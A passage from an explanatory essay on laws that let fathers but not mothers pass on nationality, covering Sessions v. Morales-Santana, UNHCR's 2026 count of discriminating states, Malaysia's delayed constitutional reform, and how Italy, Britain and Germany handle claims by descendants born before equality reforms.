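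The two courts also gave different weight to family ties. Genovese's father had refused to acknowledge him, so the American majority might have seen in his case the absent relationship it was worried about. But Maltese law depended on whether the parents were married, which is a poor guide to whether a particular father knows his child.

### United States: *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*

American law also required a citizen parent to have lived in the United States before the child's birth. When Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962, married parents and unmarried fathers with foreign partners needed ten years of residence, including five after the age of 14, while unmarried mothers needed only one continuous year. The ten-year rule also kept some Okinawan children from being American. Congress later reduced it to five years, including at least two after the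 age of 14.

Morales-Santana's father, José Morales, was an American citizen from Puerto Rico. He left for a job in the Dominican Republic in 1919, 20 days before his 19th birthday, and so fell 20 days short of the required five years in the United States after the age of 14. He later married his son's mother and accepted the boy as his child. Morales-Santana moved to the United States at 13. In 2000, the government began proceedings to deport him for criminal convictions. He argued that he had been a citizen from birth, since an American mother in his father's position would easily have met the one-year requirement.

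In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the difference in residence requirements was unconstitutional. Justice Ginsburg, who had joined the dissent in *Nguyen*, wrote the opinion. She did not overrule *Nguyen*, which was about establishing a tie between parent and child. The residence requirement concerned the parent's tie to the United States, and a man does not need more years than a woman to absorb a country's values.

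The government argued that the longer period protected the child's connection to the United States. An unmarried mother was usually the only legal parent at birth, but an unmarried father would become a second legal parent alongside a foreign mother, and the government said his longer residence could offset her influence. Ginsburg replied that this assumed the foreign father of an American woman's child would stay out of the child's life. The rule also served its stated purpose poorly. A child could be a citizen because the mother had once spent a year in the United States, even if she never returned, while a child raised there by an American father was excluded if he was a few days short of the longer requirement.

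The government's second justification was that the shorter period for mothers prevented statelessness. Ginsburg relied partly on Collins, who had examined hundreds of official memoranda from before 1940 and found concern about statelessness among American mothers' children in only one. Experts also told the Court that at the relevant time, women in at least 30 countries generally could not pass their nationality to children born there outside marriage. In as many as 45 countries, women could not pass it to such children born abroad to foreign fathers. The child of an unmarried American man and a foreign woman could therefore be stateless too, which weakened the government's argument for a shorter period for mothers alone.

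### Winning the argument and losing the case

Having found the rule unconstitutional, the Court had to decide which residence period should apply to everyone. It reasoned in four steps:

1. A court can end unequal treatment by giving the benefit to the excluded group or by withdrawing it from the favored group. The Constitution requires equality but does not say which method to use.
2. The choice depends on what Congress would have wanted had it known that the law was unconstitutional.
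3. Courts usually extend the benefit. In earlier cases about welfare payments, Congress had granted a benefit generally and then excluded some people, so striking out the exclusion helped them. Here, the one-year rule for mothers was itself the exception. Striking it out left the longer general rule.
4. Congress had long treated residence as important evidence of attachment to the country. If the Court gave unmarried fathers the one-year rule, married parents would still need five years, and it seemed unlikely that Congress wanted to disadvantage married couples' children.

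The Court therefore applied the longer period to unmarried mothers. The table uses the current five-year requirement for a parent whose partner is foreign.

| Citizen parent | Before the ruling | If the Court had extended the mothers' rule to unmarried fathers | After the ruling, for future births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married mother or father | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Unmarried father | 5 years | 1 year | 5 years |
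| Unmarried mother | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |

This is levelling down, and it did not help Morales-Santana. He had shown that the law discriminated against his father, but his father still did not meet the general requirement. Six justices found the law unconstitutional, but all eight who took part refused Morales-Santana citizenship, according to Oxford University Press' *Morales-Santana v. Sessions*.

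Levelling down removes the official judgment that one sex makes less responsible parents. It also leaves Congress free to choose a shorter period for everyone. Extending the mothers' rule only to unmarried fathers, the obvious alternative, would have created a new inequality between married and unmarried parents, as the middle column of the table shows.

Rewire's *In 'Sessions v. Morales-Santana,' Ginsburg Fails to Connect Equality and Justice* (2017) favored a one-year rule for all citizen parents. That would have avoided the new inequality, but the Court would have had to replace the rule that governed most of these births.

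Even so, the remedy burdened future unmarried mothers and their children, none of whom had taken part in the case. Take Care's *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy* criticized the Court for choosing the "mean remedy" over the "nice" one. In *Nguyen*, O'Connor had favored extending benefits partly because doing so avoids harming people who are not before the court, and Ginsburg had joined that opinion. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with the Court's concern about statelessness. The Court treated the danger to fathers' children as a reason to reject the old rule, then made citizenship harder to obtain for mothers' children, some of whom face the same danger.

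The ruling also did not make the law equal for people already born. The Court applied the longer period only to future births, so existing children of unmarried mothers were still covered by the old one-year rule, while people in Morales-Santana's position remained foreigners. Levelling down also gives future claimants less reason to sue, since the only result of winning may be a worse rule for someone else.

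### Four questions about a preference

The judges used different legal tests, but their disagreements come down to four questions:

- Is the aim legitimate?
- Does the trait that the law uses track the aim?
- Would a direct test do as well?
- Who bears the cost of error?

A government must have a legitimate aim beyond the preference itself. In *Dow*, the government said that it wanted to preserve a male-oriented society, which amounts to using the inequality to justify itself. Ensuring a connection to the country, protecting security and reliably proving parentage are all acceptable aims. In American law, the aim must also be genuine, so a government cannot rely on one that its lawyers invented in response to a lawsuit.

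A trait tracks an aim if knowing the trait helps an official judge whether the aim is met. A parent's sex tracks proof of parentage at birth very closely, because the woman who gives birth is visibly the mother. It is a much weaker guide to who will raise the child. It is no guide at all to whether the child is dangerous, which is why the Canadian government lost. The same trait can therefore be a good basis for one rule and a bad basis for another in the same nationality law.

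A direct test checks the fact that is relevant under the law, using a DNA result for biological parentage, for example, or evidence of contact for a relationship. O'Connor explained that under the most lenient American standard, the availability of a better alternative, such as a direct test, is irrelevant as long as the legislature's choice is rational. Under heightened scrutiny, it counts heavily against a law that distinguishes by sex. Direct tests also cause delay, expense and intrusion into family life. If these burdens are too great, a simple rule based on a trait may be justified even though it is sometimes wrong.

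Courts gave the least systematic attention to the consequences of error. Any rule will exclude some children with real ties to a country and include others with none. A state that includes too many takes on duties to people who may never live there, but if it excludes too many, particular children can lose their home or have no nationality. The person who suffers is often not the one who could have prevented the mistake. Boulais had 18 years to sign a statement, but it was his son, Nguyen, who faced deportation, and the deadline had passed by the time Nguyen was an adult.

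The cases can reasonably be read to mean that a preference is arbitrary if it fails either of the first two questions. Convenience cannot justify using a trait unrelated to the aim. When the trait is a useful but imperfect guide, the last two questions require a judgment of degree. The more a rule harms the people it wrongly excludes, and the less they could have done to avoid that harm, the more effort a state should make to test directly for what it wants to know.

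## 2000 to 2026: reforms, and the laws that still prefer fathers

Since 2000, fifteen states have given mothers the same or very nearly the same right as fathers to pass on nationality. According to UNHCR, ten of them had done so by 2011: Sri Lanka, Egypt, Algeria, Indonesia, Morocco, Bangladesh, Kenya, Tunisia, Yemen and Monaco. Senegal, Suriname, Madagascar and Sierra Leone had followed by 2017, and Liberia followed in 2022. Malaysia's parliament passed a similar reform in 2024, but it had not taken effect by mid-November 2026.

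The pace of reform has slowed, perhaps because the governments most willing to change have already done so. But early resistance did not always last. Egypt defended the father's priority more fully than any other state that made a reservation to Article 9(2) of CEDAW, yet it was among the first to reform.

### The count in March 2026

According to the survey that UNHCR and UN Women published on March 6, 2026, 24 states deny mothers who are nationals from birth an equal right to pass nationality to their biological children. Half of these states are in the Middle East and North Africa. The table shows each state's position on CEDAW.

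| Region | Party with a reservation to Article 9(2) | Party without one | Not a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa (12) | Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates | Iraq, Libya, Mauritania | |
| Asia and the Pacific (5) | Brunei, Malaysia | Kiribati, Nepal | Iran |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (5) | | Burundi, Eswatini, Togo | Somalia, Sudan |
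| The Americas (2) | The Bahamas | Barbados | |

Whatever the legal effect of the twelve reservations, nine other states have no reservation to Article 9(2), and their laws still conflict with it. Eight of them accepted the article in full, and Iraq no longer excludes it. UNHCR's list of parties without a reservation omits Togo, apparently by mistake, since its totals add up only if Togo is included.

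Four more states bring the total to 28, all of them parties to CEDAW without a reservation. In Yemen and the Dominican Republic, the inequality affects naturalised mothers. A naturalised Dominican father can pass his new nationality to his existing children by recognising them, but a naturalised mother can do so only if the father has not recognised them or if she has custody. In Madagascar and Mauritius, it affects adoptive mothers. A Mauritian woman can pass her nationality to a child she adopts alone, but if she adopts with her husband, the child's nationality depends only on his.

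These figures describe written law, so UNHCR includes Togo even though officials there accept a mother's nationality in practice. UNHCR leaves out people born before a reform who still cannot benefit from it. It also leaves out rules on spouses, which still treat men and women differently in about 45 states.

Other governments have often raised the issue through the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records and make recommendations. UNHCR found at least 209 recommendations about mothers and nationality between 2008 and 2025, 192 of them addressed to the 24 states. Those states accepted 28% of these. Accepting a recommendation commits a state to act, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. Bahrain accepted twelve, more than any other state, but a Bahraini mother can still pass on her nationality only if the father is unknown or has not established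 legal parentage.

### How far the 24 laws differ

UNHCR sorts the laws by how likely they are to leave a child stateless. The riskiest allow mothers no exceptions or very few, and a larger group allows some. UNHCR puts one state in a lower-risk category because children there can acquire nationality by application, and it lists Malaysia separately because of its pending reform. The laws can also be grouped by what a mother with a foreign husband can do:

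- **Nothing, or almost nothing.** Somali law makes no exceptions. Qatari law makes none either, even for a child who would be stateless, although a Qatari mother's child has priority for naturalisation after more than 25 years' residence.
- **Pass on her nationality only if something is wrong on the father's side.** Nine states have rules of this kind: Bahrain, Burundi, Eswatini, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Syria and Togo. Typically the father must be unknown, stateless or not legally the father.
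- **Apply, or wait for the child to apply.** Brunei, Iran, Nepal, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates offer some procedure for the child of a known foreign father.
- **Pass on her nationality at home but not abroad.** In the Bahamas, Barbados, Iraq, Kiribati, Malaysia and Mauritania, mothers have equal or nearly equal rights over children born in the country. The inequality mainly affects births abroad.

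A mother in the last group can avoid the problem by giving birth in her home country, if she can afford to travel and her health and job allow it. Four of these six states are former British territories whose laws still resemble the combination of rules Britain had until 1983.

### When the father's nationality does not reach the child

UNHCR lists five reasons a father may not pass his nationality to his child. In each case, the child may be left stateless if the mother cannot pass on hers, and whether she can depends on the reason.

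| Why the father's nationality fails | The mother's can replace it, for example in | It cannot, for example in |
|---|---|---|
| He is stateless | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Togo; Jordan, if the child is born there | Bahrain and Syria, if he is the legal father |
| His state's law does not cover the child | Iran, Brunei and Sudan, by application | Bahrain, Jordan and Syria |
| He is unknown | Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Mauritania; Syria, if the child is born there | Somalia and Qatar |
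| He cannot complete the formalities | Oman, if he has died or abandoned the family, after years of residence | Bahrain and Jordan, if he is the legal father and has a known nationality |
| He refuses to complete them | The United Arab Emirates, by application from the age of six | Sudan, if he also refuses permission during the marriage |

Exceptions are most common when the father is unknown. A government can make that exception without giving up the principle that a child belongs to the father's state, because no other state can claim the child through him. Exceptions are rarer when the father is known and married to the mother but the child does not get his nationality. Italy's 1912 law at least covered children whose father's state did not give them his nationality, but Bahrain's law today does not.

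In Sudan, a father can decline to register the child with his own state and, by withholding his permission, also stop the mother from applying to hers. The application procedure therefore fails in one of the situations where a mother most needs it.

Many of the remedies also become available only at adulthood. The child of a Saudi mother and a foreign father can apply only within a year of reaching adulthood, and must be a permanent resident, speak fluent Arabic and have no conviction or imprisonment of more than six months. A child born abroad to a Bahamian mother and her foreign husband can apply between 18 and 21. These procedures can help an adult who wants to vote or work, but not a stateless seven-year-old who needs a school place or a passport.

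### Equality in one sentence

UNHCR uses Kenya's 2010 constitution to show how simple a full reform can be. One sentence makes a child a citizen if "either the mother or father" is a citizen, wherever the child is born, and it ended the old inequality between mothers and fathers over births abroad. The child gets citizenship automatically, so officials have no application to refuse and no reason to ask about the other parent.

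Nepal is still one of the 24, although its constitution includes a similar sentence. Its constitution and nationality law both allow citizenship by descent if either parent is Nepali, but other provisions in the same texts limit this. If a Nepali woman is married to a foreigner, her child can obtain citizenship only by naturalisation, and only if the child has not taken the father's nationality. The Kenyan formula would therefore achieve little in a country that kept its old exceptions.

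In Burundi, Sudan and Togo, the constitution treats mothers and fathers equally, but an older nationality law does not. The constitution should prevail, but UNHCR warns that officials may follow the nationality law because it is more specific and closer to their daily work. Sudan's constitution gives anyone born to a Sudanese mother or father an "inalienable right" to nationality, but an executive regulation requires the mother to have the father's permission. In Togo, practice has followed the constitution, and a child can acquire nationality by presenting the mother's certificate of Togolese nationality.

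A constitutional guarantee can thus settle the matter or change nothing, depending on what officials do. UNHCR does not count the Gambia, Lesotho or Zimbabwe, whose citizenship acts also contain unequal rules, because their constitutions clearly prevail. It still recommends amending the acts, which would spare families from having to prove to a registrar or court that the statute no longer applies.

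Eswatini is a harder case because the unequal rule is in the constitution as well as the statute. In *Machakata v. Minister Home Affairs*, filed in 2023, the applicants asked the High Court to interpret the statute so that it does not discriminate. The home affairs ministry does not oppose that interpretation. The government could also propose an amendment, which would be more secure than relying on judges to reinterpret the rule.

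### Applications instead of automatic nationality

Some governments have let mothers or children apply for nationality while still granting it automatically to the children of fathers who are citizens. Since 2017, children of Emirati mothers and foreign fathers have been able to apply from the age of six, whether born in the country or abroad. Iran's 2019 reform let mothers apply wherever the child was born, subject to security screening. Children there can apply for themselves once they turn 18.

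These changes give a procedure to families who previously had none, but they leave officials a lot of discretion. UNHCR reports that practice in Iran varies between provinces. The parents must also have married under Sharia law.

A right that depends on a special procedure is also easier to narrow. In July 2024, the Iranian government submitted a bill that would have limited applications to children of officially registered marriages and added further checks. In January 2025, the government asked parliament to return the bill for revision, so the 2019 law remains in force. The bill would have affected Iranian fathers with foreign wives less, because their children do not use the procedure.

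In 2025, Oman eased its rules for widowed and divorced mothers, cutting both the waiting period and the child's required residence from ten years to five. Both remain ten years for mothers whose foreign husbands have abandoned them. A mother who still lives with her foreign husband cannot use the procedure, so the rule gives a family something to gain from a divorce. Italy's Constitutional Court said much the same in 1975 of the law that took away a wife's citizenship.

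Nepal amended its law in September 2025 so that a Nepali mother's own declaration is enough for her child to claim citizenship when the father is unidentified or untraceable. Such children could already claim it, but the mother had to provide supporting proof. It is difficult to prove that a man cannot be found, and UNHCR says the process was humiliating enough to deter many women from applying. The amendment does not help the child of a Nepali woman whose foreign husband is known, although the Supreme Court ordered officials in 2013 and again in 2018 to decide citizenship applications without delay.

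### Kuwait and the Bahamas

Kuwait moved in the opposite direction in 2024. The government stopped allowing a child born there to a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father to apply for nationality if the father had died or the parents had divorced. A Kuwaiti mother's child can now apply only as an adult, and only if the father is unknown or has not established paternity. The state has discretion over whether to grant the application. In July 2024, the League of Arab States, to which Kuwait belongs, formally launched a declaration urging its members to strengthen women's right to pass on nationality.

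The citizenship rules of the Bahamas are in its constitution, so changing them requires a referendum. Voters rejected proposals for equality in 2002 and again in 2016, when the ballot contained four amendments. One would have let married Bahamian women pass citizenship to children born abroad, another concerned foreign husbands, and a third concerned the children of unmarried Bahamian fathers. The fourth would have added sex to the constitution's definition of discrimination, and opponents argued that it would lead to same-sex marriage. All four failed, including those unrelated to that argument.

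In 2023, the Privy Council, the country's highest court, reached part of the same result by interpreting the constitution. It held that children born in the Bahamas to unmarried Bahamian fathers and foreign mothers are citizens from birth. Officials had read the constitution as giving them only a right to apply at 18. The ruling helped these fathers but not married Bahamian mothers who give birth abroad, whose exclusion is too explicit for a court to interpret away. The government has accepted eight recommendations to change the law, but it cannot carry them out without voters' approval.

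### The reasons governments give

Governments still defend unequal rules as preventing dual nationality, though some of these laws, like Egypt's old one, allow it when the father is the national. A child born in Kiribati who acquires another nationality at birth generally does not become a Kiribati national unless the father is a Kiribati citizen or the child has an ancestor born there before 1900. A child with a Kiribati father and a foreign mother can have two nationalities in circumstances where a child with a Kiribati mother and a foreign father may have only one.

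Mauritania's law lets a child born there to a Mauritanian mother and a foreign father renounce Mauritanian nationality shortly before adulthood. UNHCR says this provision was originally intended to prevent dual nationality. Mauritania has largely given up that aim, and since 2021 Mauritanians have been able to hold two nationalities. But a child born abroad to a Mauritanian mother and a foreign father must still wait until the year before adulthood to choose Mauritanian nationality, while the child of a Mauritanian father has it from birth.

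The main argument against reform in Lebanon is demographic. The political system divides parliamentary seats and senior offices among religious communities, and politicians have objected that giving nationality to the children of Lebanese women and Palestinian or Syrian men would upset the balance. In Jordan, opponents of reform have argued that giving nationality to the children of Palestinian fathers would weaken Palestinians' claim to return.

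Equal rights for mothers would add citizens, and a government may reasonably consider how many people it can support. But Lebanese and Jordanian men also marry Palestinians, and they pass on their nationality to every child. Critics of the father-only rule therefore reply that the objection is about whether the citizen who marries a Palestinian is a man or a woman. If more refugee men than refugee women married Lebanese citizens, the sex of the Lebanese parent would help predict how many citizens the change would add. It would still not measure a particular child's connection to Lebanon, and a child who has lived there since birth would be denied nationality. A government worried about numbers could set a residence condition or a limit on generations born abroad for mothers and fathers alike.

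Iran gives security as its reason for screening the children of Iranian women and foreign men. Screening a newborn can only mean investigating the family, and an Iranian man's foreign wife could be as much of a risk as an Iranian woman's foreign husband. Yet the foreign wife's children become Iranian automatically. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the same kind of distinction in Mark Benner's case.

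Some governments and their supporters also cite religion or tradition, but nine of the fifteen states that have reformed since 2000 have Muslim majorities. Their reforms don't settle what Islamic law requires, though they make it hard to argue that a Muslim country cannot let mothers pass on nationality.

### Malaysia's unfinished reform

In Malaysia, mothers and married fathers have equal rights to pass on citizenship to children born in the country. A Malaysian father can pass on citizenship automatically to a child born abroad, but a Malaysian mother has had to ask the government to register the child.

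The constitution had said "whose father" is a citizen. The government's 2024 bill, Parlimen Malaysia's *Akta Perlembagaan (Pindaan) 2024* (2024), replaced those two words with a phrase meaning "and at least one of whose parents". This is close to the Kenyan formula, but the bill added conditions for both sexes. Parents would have to register a birth abroad within a year, unless the government allowed more time. The child would have to swear an oath of allegiance between 18 and 22 or lose citizenship. Mothers would gain a right while fathers' existing right became more conditional, as under the American law of 1934.

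Other parts of the bill took rights away from different people. A child born in Malaysia to a permanent resident would no longer become a citizen automatically, and the age limit for some discretionary applications would fall from 21 to 18. The bill's explanatory statement cites the voting age and the legal definition of a child as reasons for the lower limit. UNHCR objects that stateless people have used this route and would have three years less to apply. Foreign wives would need an adequate knowledge of Malay to register as citizens.

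Before introducing the bill, the government dropped even stricter proposals on foundlings and stateless children born in Malaysia. UNICEF Malaysia (2024) welcomed that decision but warned that the remaining restrictions would harm children. After further criticism, the bill went to three parliamentary committees, according to SAYS's *Parliament passes law allowing mothers to pass on citizenship*. The lower house approved it on October 17, 2024, by 206 votes to 1. Groups working on statelessness responded with a joint statement, Nationality For All's *One step forward, one step back* (2024), which welcomed equality for mothers but criticised the losses for other vulnerable groups.

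The upper house completed the vote in December 2024. The reform's status since then is harder to establish because sources use "royal assent" and "gazetted" for different steps. UNHCR said in March 2026 that the reform still awaited royal assent and publication in the official Gazette, but Malaysiakini's *'Every day a child is born to suffer,' group laments* (2026) reports that the amendments were gazetted in March 2025.

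The likely explanation is in section 1(2) of the bill, which says the Act takes effect on a date that the King appoints by a separate notice in the Gazette. The government could therefore have published the Act in 2025 without bringing it into force. In August 2025 the minister responsible, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told parliament that the enforcement date needed royal assent under section 1(2), as Malay Mail (2025) reported.

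Other documents don't resolve the discrepancy. The Star's *King grants royal assent to 20 Acts* (2025) lists a Constitution (Amendment) Act 2025, but this may be a different law. The editorial note to UNHCR's online copy of the *Constitution of Malaysia (as amended up to 2009)* mentions a 2025 amendment to three articles unrelated to citizenship. Most of the evidence is consistent with the reform having been published in March 2025 and then awaiting a commencement notice. On either account, the reform is not in force.

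Saifuddin at first attributed the delay to paperwork. The ministry had to revise citizenship rules from 1964, which contain 57 provisions, and replace outdated forms at Malaysian missions abroad. In August 2025, he expected full enforcement by the middle or end of 2026. In February 2026, he gave a target of June 1, according to Malay Mail (2026). The Star's *Saifuddin* (2026) reported that on June 9, after the target had passed, he said the government was in the final phase of choosing a new date.

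His statements that autumn are hard to reconcile. In September, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition, he said the King had already set the date and the government would announce it once preparations were complete. In October, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt ready to implement new citizenship rules* (2026), he said the government was ready and was waiting only for the King to set a date. The Star's *Govt urged to end citizenship limbo for overseas-born children* (2026) reported that the amendment was still unenforced on November 17. Two days later, *How long must our children wait in limbo?* (2026), a commentary from the Malaysian reform group Aliran, asked why the country was still waiting.

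The government has been approving applications in the meantime. Saifuddin said in August 2025 that the government had approved 1,980 applications since the start of 2024 and rejected none, with about 100 new ones arriving each month. By September 2026, he put total applications for children born abroad to Malaysian mothers at about 7,000, with only a few hundred undecided. If officials refuse almost nobody, the procedure does little to select citizens and mainly adds paperwork and uncertainty for mothers. The government could end both by bringing the amendment into force.

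The delay also has a permanent effect because section 12 of the bill excludes everyone born before the commencement date. Each postponement adds children to the group that will never receive citizenship automatically under the new rule. A 2025 court settlement gives children born abroad before the commencement date another way to apply. The Joint Action Group for Gender Equality, a coalition of Malaysian women's organisations, said in October 2026 that another child was born each day to suffer the effects of the unenforced law.

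## 2002 to 2026: claims by people whose mothers could not pass on nationality

Like Britain's 1981 Act, Malaysia's amendment will help only children born after it takes effect. Legislators often choose this limit because it leaves existing records unchanged. But children excluded by the old law cannot pass on the nationality they were denied, so a father-only rule can affect people born decades after its repeal. Since 2002, several countries have tried to fix this, with very different results for later generations.

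### Four generations of one family

Suppose Pietro, born in 1890, is a national of state A and emigrates to state B. His daughter Rosa is born there in 1920, her son Luis in 1950 and Luis's son Marco in 1985. Each of them marries a national of B, Rosa keeps her nationality when she marries, and state A lets nationality pass through any number of generations abroad. In 1980, state A replaces its father-only rule with an either-parent rule.

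| Is this person a national of A? | No reform | Reform for future births only | The same reform, plus a right for Luis to register from 2005 | Retroactive reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietro, born 1890 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rosa, born 1920 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luis, born 1950 | No | No | From 2005 | From birth |
| Marco, born 1985 | No | No | No | From birth |

Marco is born five years after the reform, when A's law treats mothers and fathers the same. But an official applying that law asks whether either of his parents was a national on the day he was born, and neither was. If Rosa had been a boy, all four would be nationals.

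A right to register is a common compromise, but it helps only Luis. He becomes a national at 55, twenty years after Marco's birth. Marco needs either a right of his own or a rule that treats his father as a national from birth.

### Italy and births before 1948

Italian officials apply the Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling in favor of mothers only to births from January 1, 1948, when the constitution took effect. Under a general doctrine, a ruling against an older law normally reaches back only to that date, because the law could not have violated the constitution before then. If an Italian woman with a foreign husband had a son in 1947 and a daughter in 1949, officials would therefore treat only the daughter as Italian.

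*Sentenza n. 4466 del 25/02/2009* (2009), a judgment of the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest ordinary court, recounts thirty years of disagreement among Italian judges over whether the children born earlier had any remedy. In 1978, the court held that a woman lost her citizenship at the moment she married a foreigner, and that the loss was final if she had married before 1948. A 1996 decision nevertheless recognised the citizenship of a man born before 1948 to an Argentine father and a mother who had lost hers by marriage. The court's United Sections, the enlarged panel that resolves such conflicts, returned to the strict view in 1998 and again in 2004.

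The United Sections changed their position in the case of Mariam E., who was born in Cairo in 1962. Her grandmother Angelina had lost her Italian citizenship by marrying an Egyptian. Mariam's father, born in 1942, therefore took only his own father's nationality and had no Italian citizenship to pass on. The lower courts rejected Mariam's claim because, in their view, Angelina had never validly used a 1975 procedure that let such women reclaim their citizenship by declaration.

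The United Sections kept the 1948 date but reconsidered its effect. Under the 1912 law, a woman could recover her citizenship when her marriage ended, so the loss depended on her staying married to a foreigner, not just on the wedding. A child's exclusion likewise depended on being that mother's child, which remained true after the birth. Both effects were still in force on January 1, 1948, when the constitution removed their legal basis. Angelina therefore regained her Italian citizenship that day, and her young son acquired his. Mariam was Italian from birth through him.

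The judges added that citizenship is a permanent status that can be claimed at any time. A descendant can go to court even after the ancestors have died, and does not need the declaration that the lower courts had required. The claim fails if an ancestor renounced Italian citizenship, but the ministry has to prove the renunciation.

One objection is that this reasoning could make a time limit meaningless, because almost any past event has continuing effects. The court's answer depends on citizenship being special, in that a person exercises it throughout life. The court also considered going back before 1948, since the constitution "recognises" women's equality as an existing right, but it stopped there because the Constitutional Court's rulings of 1975 and 1983 had gone no further.

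Officials had worried that a broad ruling would lead to many more claims from emigrants' descendants. The Corte di Cassazione replied that this worry could not determine what the law meant, and that parliament had in any case been making it easier for these descendants to recover citizenship.

Even after the ruling, people who claim citizenship through an Italian mother whose child was born before 1948 have had to go to court. The Consulate of Italy in Detroit's *Eligibility verification* page still says that they cannot apply through a consulate but can bring a case in Italy. People with similar claims through men can apply at the consulate for the same citizenship.

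A second decision of the United Sections (Corte di Cassazione, 2026) removed another obstacle. Rina Laveder had emigrated from Italy to Venezuela, where her son Gustavo was born in 1946. She became a Venezuelan citizen in 1954. The lower courts held that Gustavo lost his Italian citizenship with hers because he was a minor living with her, although a Rome court had recognised his brother as Italian in 2016. The United Sections ruled that a child who also had the nationality of the country of birth kept Italian citizenship whatever the parent did later. Recent decisions had applied the lower courts' stricter view to claims through fathers as well, and the lawyer Marco Mellone told ABC News that it may have affected several hundred thousand families (*Italy’s highest court strengthens citizenship claims by descendants of Italian emigrants*, 2026).

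The 2026 ruling also applies the same rule on loss of citizenship to mothers and fathers. A child whose only nationality is Italian can lose it when either parent naturalises abroad, if the child lives with that parent and acquires the new nationality as a result.

### The 2025 limits on Italian descent

In March 2025, the Italian government restricted citizenship by descent for people born abroad with another nationality, including those already born. The law treats them as never having been Italian unless they claimed citizenship by March 27, 2025, have a parent or grandparent with only Italian citizenship, or have a parent who lived in Italy for two continuous years after becoming Italian and before the child's birth. The old rules, including the 2009 judgment, still apply to claims filed in court by the deadline.

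The limits apply to descent through men and women alike, but an exception to them is harder on women's descendants. People with a consular appointment confirmed by the deadline remained under the old rules even if they had not yet applied. Those with a pre-1948 maternal claim could not use this exception because consulates do not accept their cases.

The test of having only Italian citizenship causes a similar problem. An Italian woman who lost her citizenship by marriage had acquired her husband's, so even if she became Italian again in 1948, she usually had two nationalities. An Italian man who married a foreigner normally had only his own. Someone in Mariam's position who filed today would probably fail because her grandmother automatically received another nationality on marriage.

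The first major challenge to these limits was a maternal claim. Eight Venezuelans traced their descent from a man born in Turin in 1837, through a line that included a woman who had a son with her foreign husband before the 1948 constitution (Corte costituzionale, *Sentenza 63/2026*, 2026). They filed on March 28, 2025, one day late, and lost. In July 2026, Italy's Constitutional Court, which had decided their case, asked the EU Court of Justice whether the limits are compatible with EU citizenship, though it said it still considered them lawful (Corte costituzionale, *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia*, 2026). ABC News expected the European proceedings to take place in 2027.

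### Britain and the registration nobody could make

Britain used legislation instead of litigation. The Home Secretary's 1979 policy of registering the children of British-born women covered only minors, so it ended when the last person born under the old Act turned 18 at the end of 2000. From April 2003, a new section 4C of the 1981 Act gave adults born before 1983 a right to register. Parliament replaced that section with a revised version in 2009.

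Under section 4C, officials must assume that the old law had always let mothers pass on citizenship on the same terms as fathers, and then ask whether the applicant would have become a citizen. But they may not assume that the applicant met the old law's other requirements, such as registration.

Those two instructions conflicted in the case of Shelley Romein, which the UK Supreme Court decided in *The Advocate General for Scotland v Romein* (2018). Romein was born in the United States in 1978 to an American father and a mother born in South Africa, who was a British citizen through her own father. When the citizen parent had been born abroad, the old law generally required the family to register a birth in a foreign country at a British consulate within a year. Romein's mother had contacted the consulate in Johannesburg while pregnant, and staff told her, correctly, that the child would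 not qualify. When Romein applied for citizenship in 2013, the government refused because nobody had registered her birth.

The judges considered three ways to read section 4C:

| Reading | Result for Romein | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the consulate would have registered her | She succeeds | Officials must guess what her parents would have done under a different law |
| Apply the registration requirement as written | She fails | Only people whom a consulate had registered by mistake could benefit |
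| Drop the requirement for claims through mothers | She succeeds | Children of fathers who failed to register still have no claim |

The Scottish appeal court had preferred the first reading, but Lord Sumption, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought it would raise questions nobody could answer. An applicant might say that under an equal law her mother would have travelled to a British territory to give birth, or that a parent would have taken a job in Crown service. Romein had evidence because her mother, not knowing the rule, had contacted a consulate. A woman who knew the rule would have had no reason to do so, and her child would have had no evidence.

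The government argued for the second reading, which follows the words of the section most closely. Lord Sumption rejected it because it would defeat the purpose of section 4C in a large share of cases. The Court therefore adopted the third reading.

A British father's child still has no claim if the parents forgot to register the birth, while a British mother's child can succeed even if the parents would have forgotten too. The UK Supreme Court did not regard this as new discrimination, because the father's family had been allowed to register the birth and the mother's family had not. That reasoning is fair, though it allows some overcorrection. Testing each family individually would require evidence that people had no reason to create under the old law.

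Section 4C corrects only one step in the family line, by treating the applicant's mother as the old law treated a father. It would help someone in Luis's position but not Marco, whose claim passes through his father to his grandmother. Excluding Marco is less unfair under British law than it looks, because the 1981 Act generally stops descent after one generation born abroad. He would usually have had no claim through a British grandfather either.

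### Germany and Malaysia

Germany's three-year declaration period ended in 1977. Parliament opened a second one, lasting ten years, on August 20, 2021. Under section 5 of the Nationality Act, people born after the constitution took effect in May 1949 can become German by declaration if they did not get German nationality because only their mother was German. The section also covers children of women who had lost German nationality by marrying a foreigner.

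The German law includes these people's descendants, so Marco could make his own declaration. It also covers some children of unmarried German fathers. Applicants do not have to prove a language level or live in Germany, but a prison sentence of two years or more for an intentional crime can exclude them.

In Malaysia, a 2025 High Court settlement changed the procedure for children born abroad to Malaysian mothers before the constitutional amendment. They previously had to apply under Article 15A of the constitution, which leaves the decision to the government. They can now apply under Article 15(2), which, according to UNHCR, provides citizenship to applicants who meet its criteria. Article 15(2) covers only people under 21, so it does not help those who had already reached that age when the settlement was made. Because the amendment is not yet in force, children born abroad to Malaysian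 mothers today also need to apply this way.

| | What a claimant must do | When nationality begins | Could Marco claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2009 judgment | Bring a court case | January 1, 1948, or birth if later | Yes, until the 2025 limits |
| Britain, section 4C | Register | On registration | No |
| Germany, 2021 law | Make a declaration by August 2031 | On declaration | Yes |
| Malaysia, 2025 settlement | Apply before turning 21 | On registration | No |

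### Certainty

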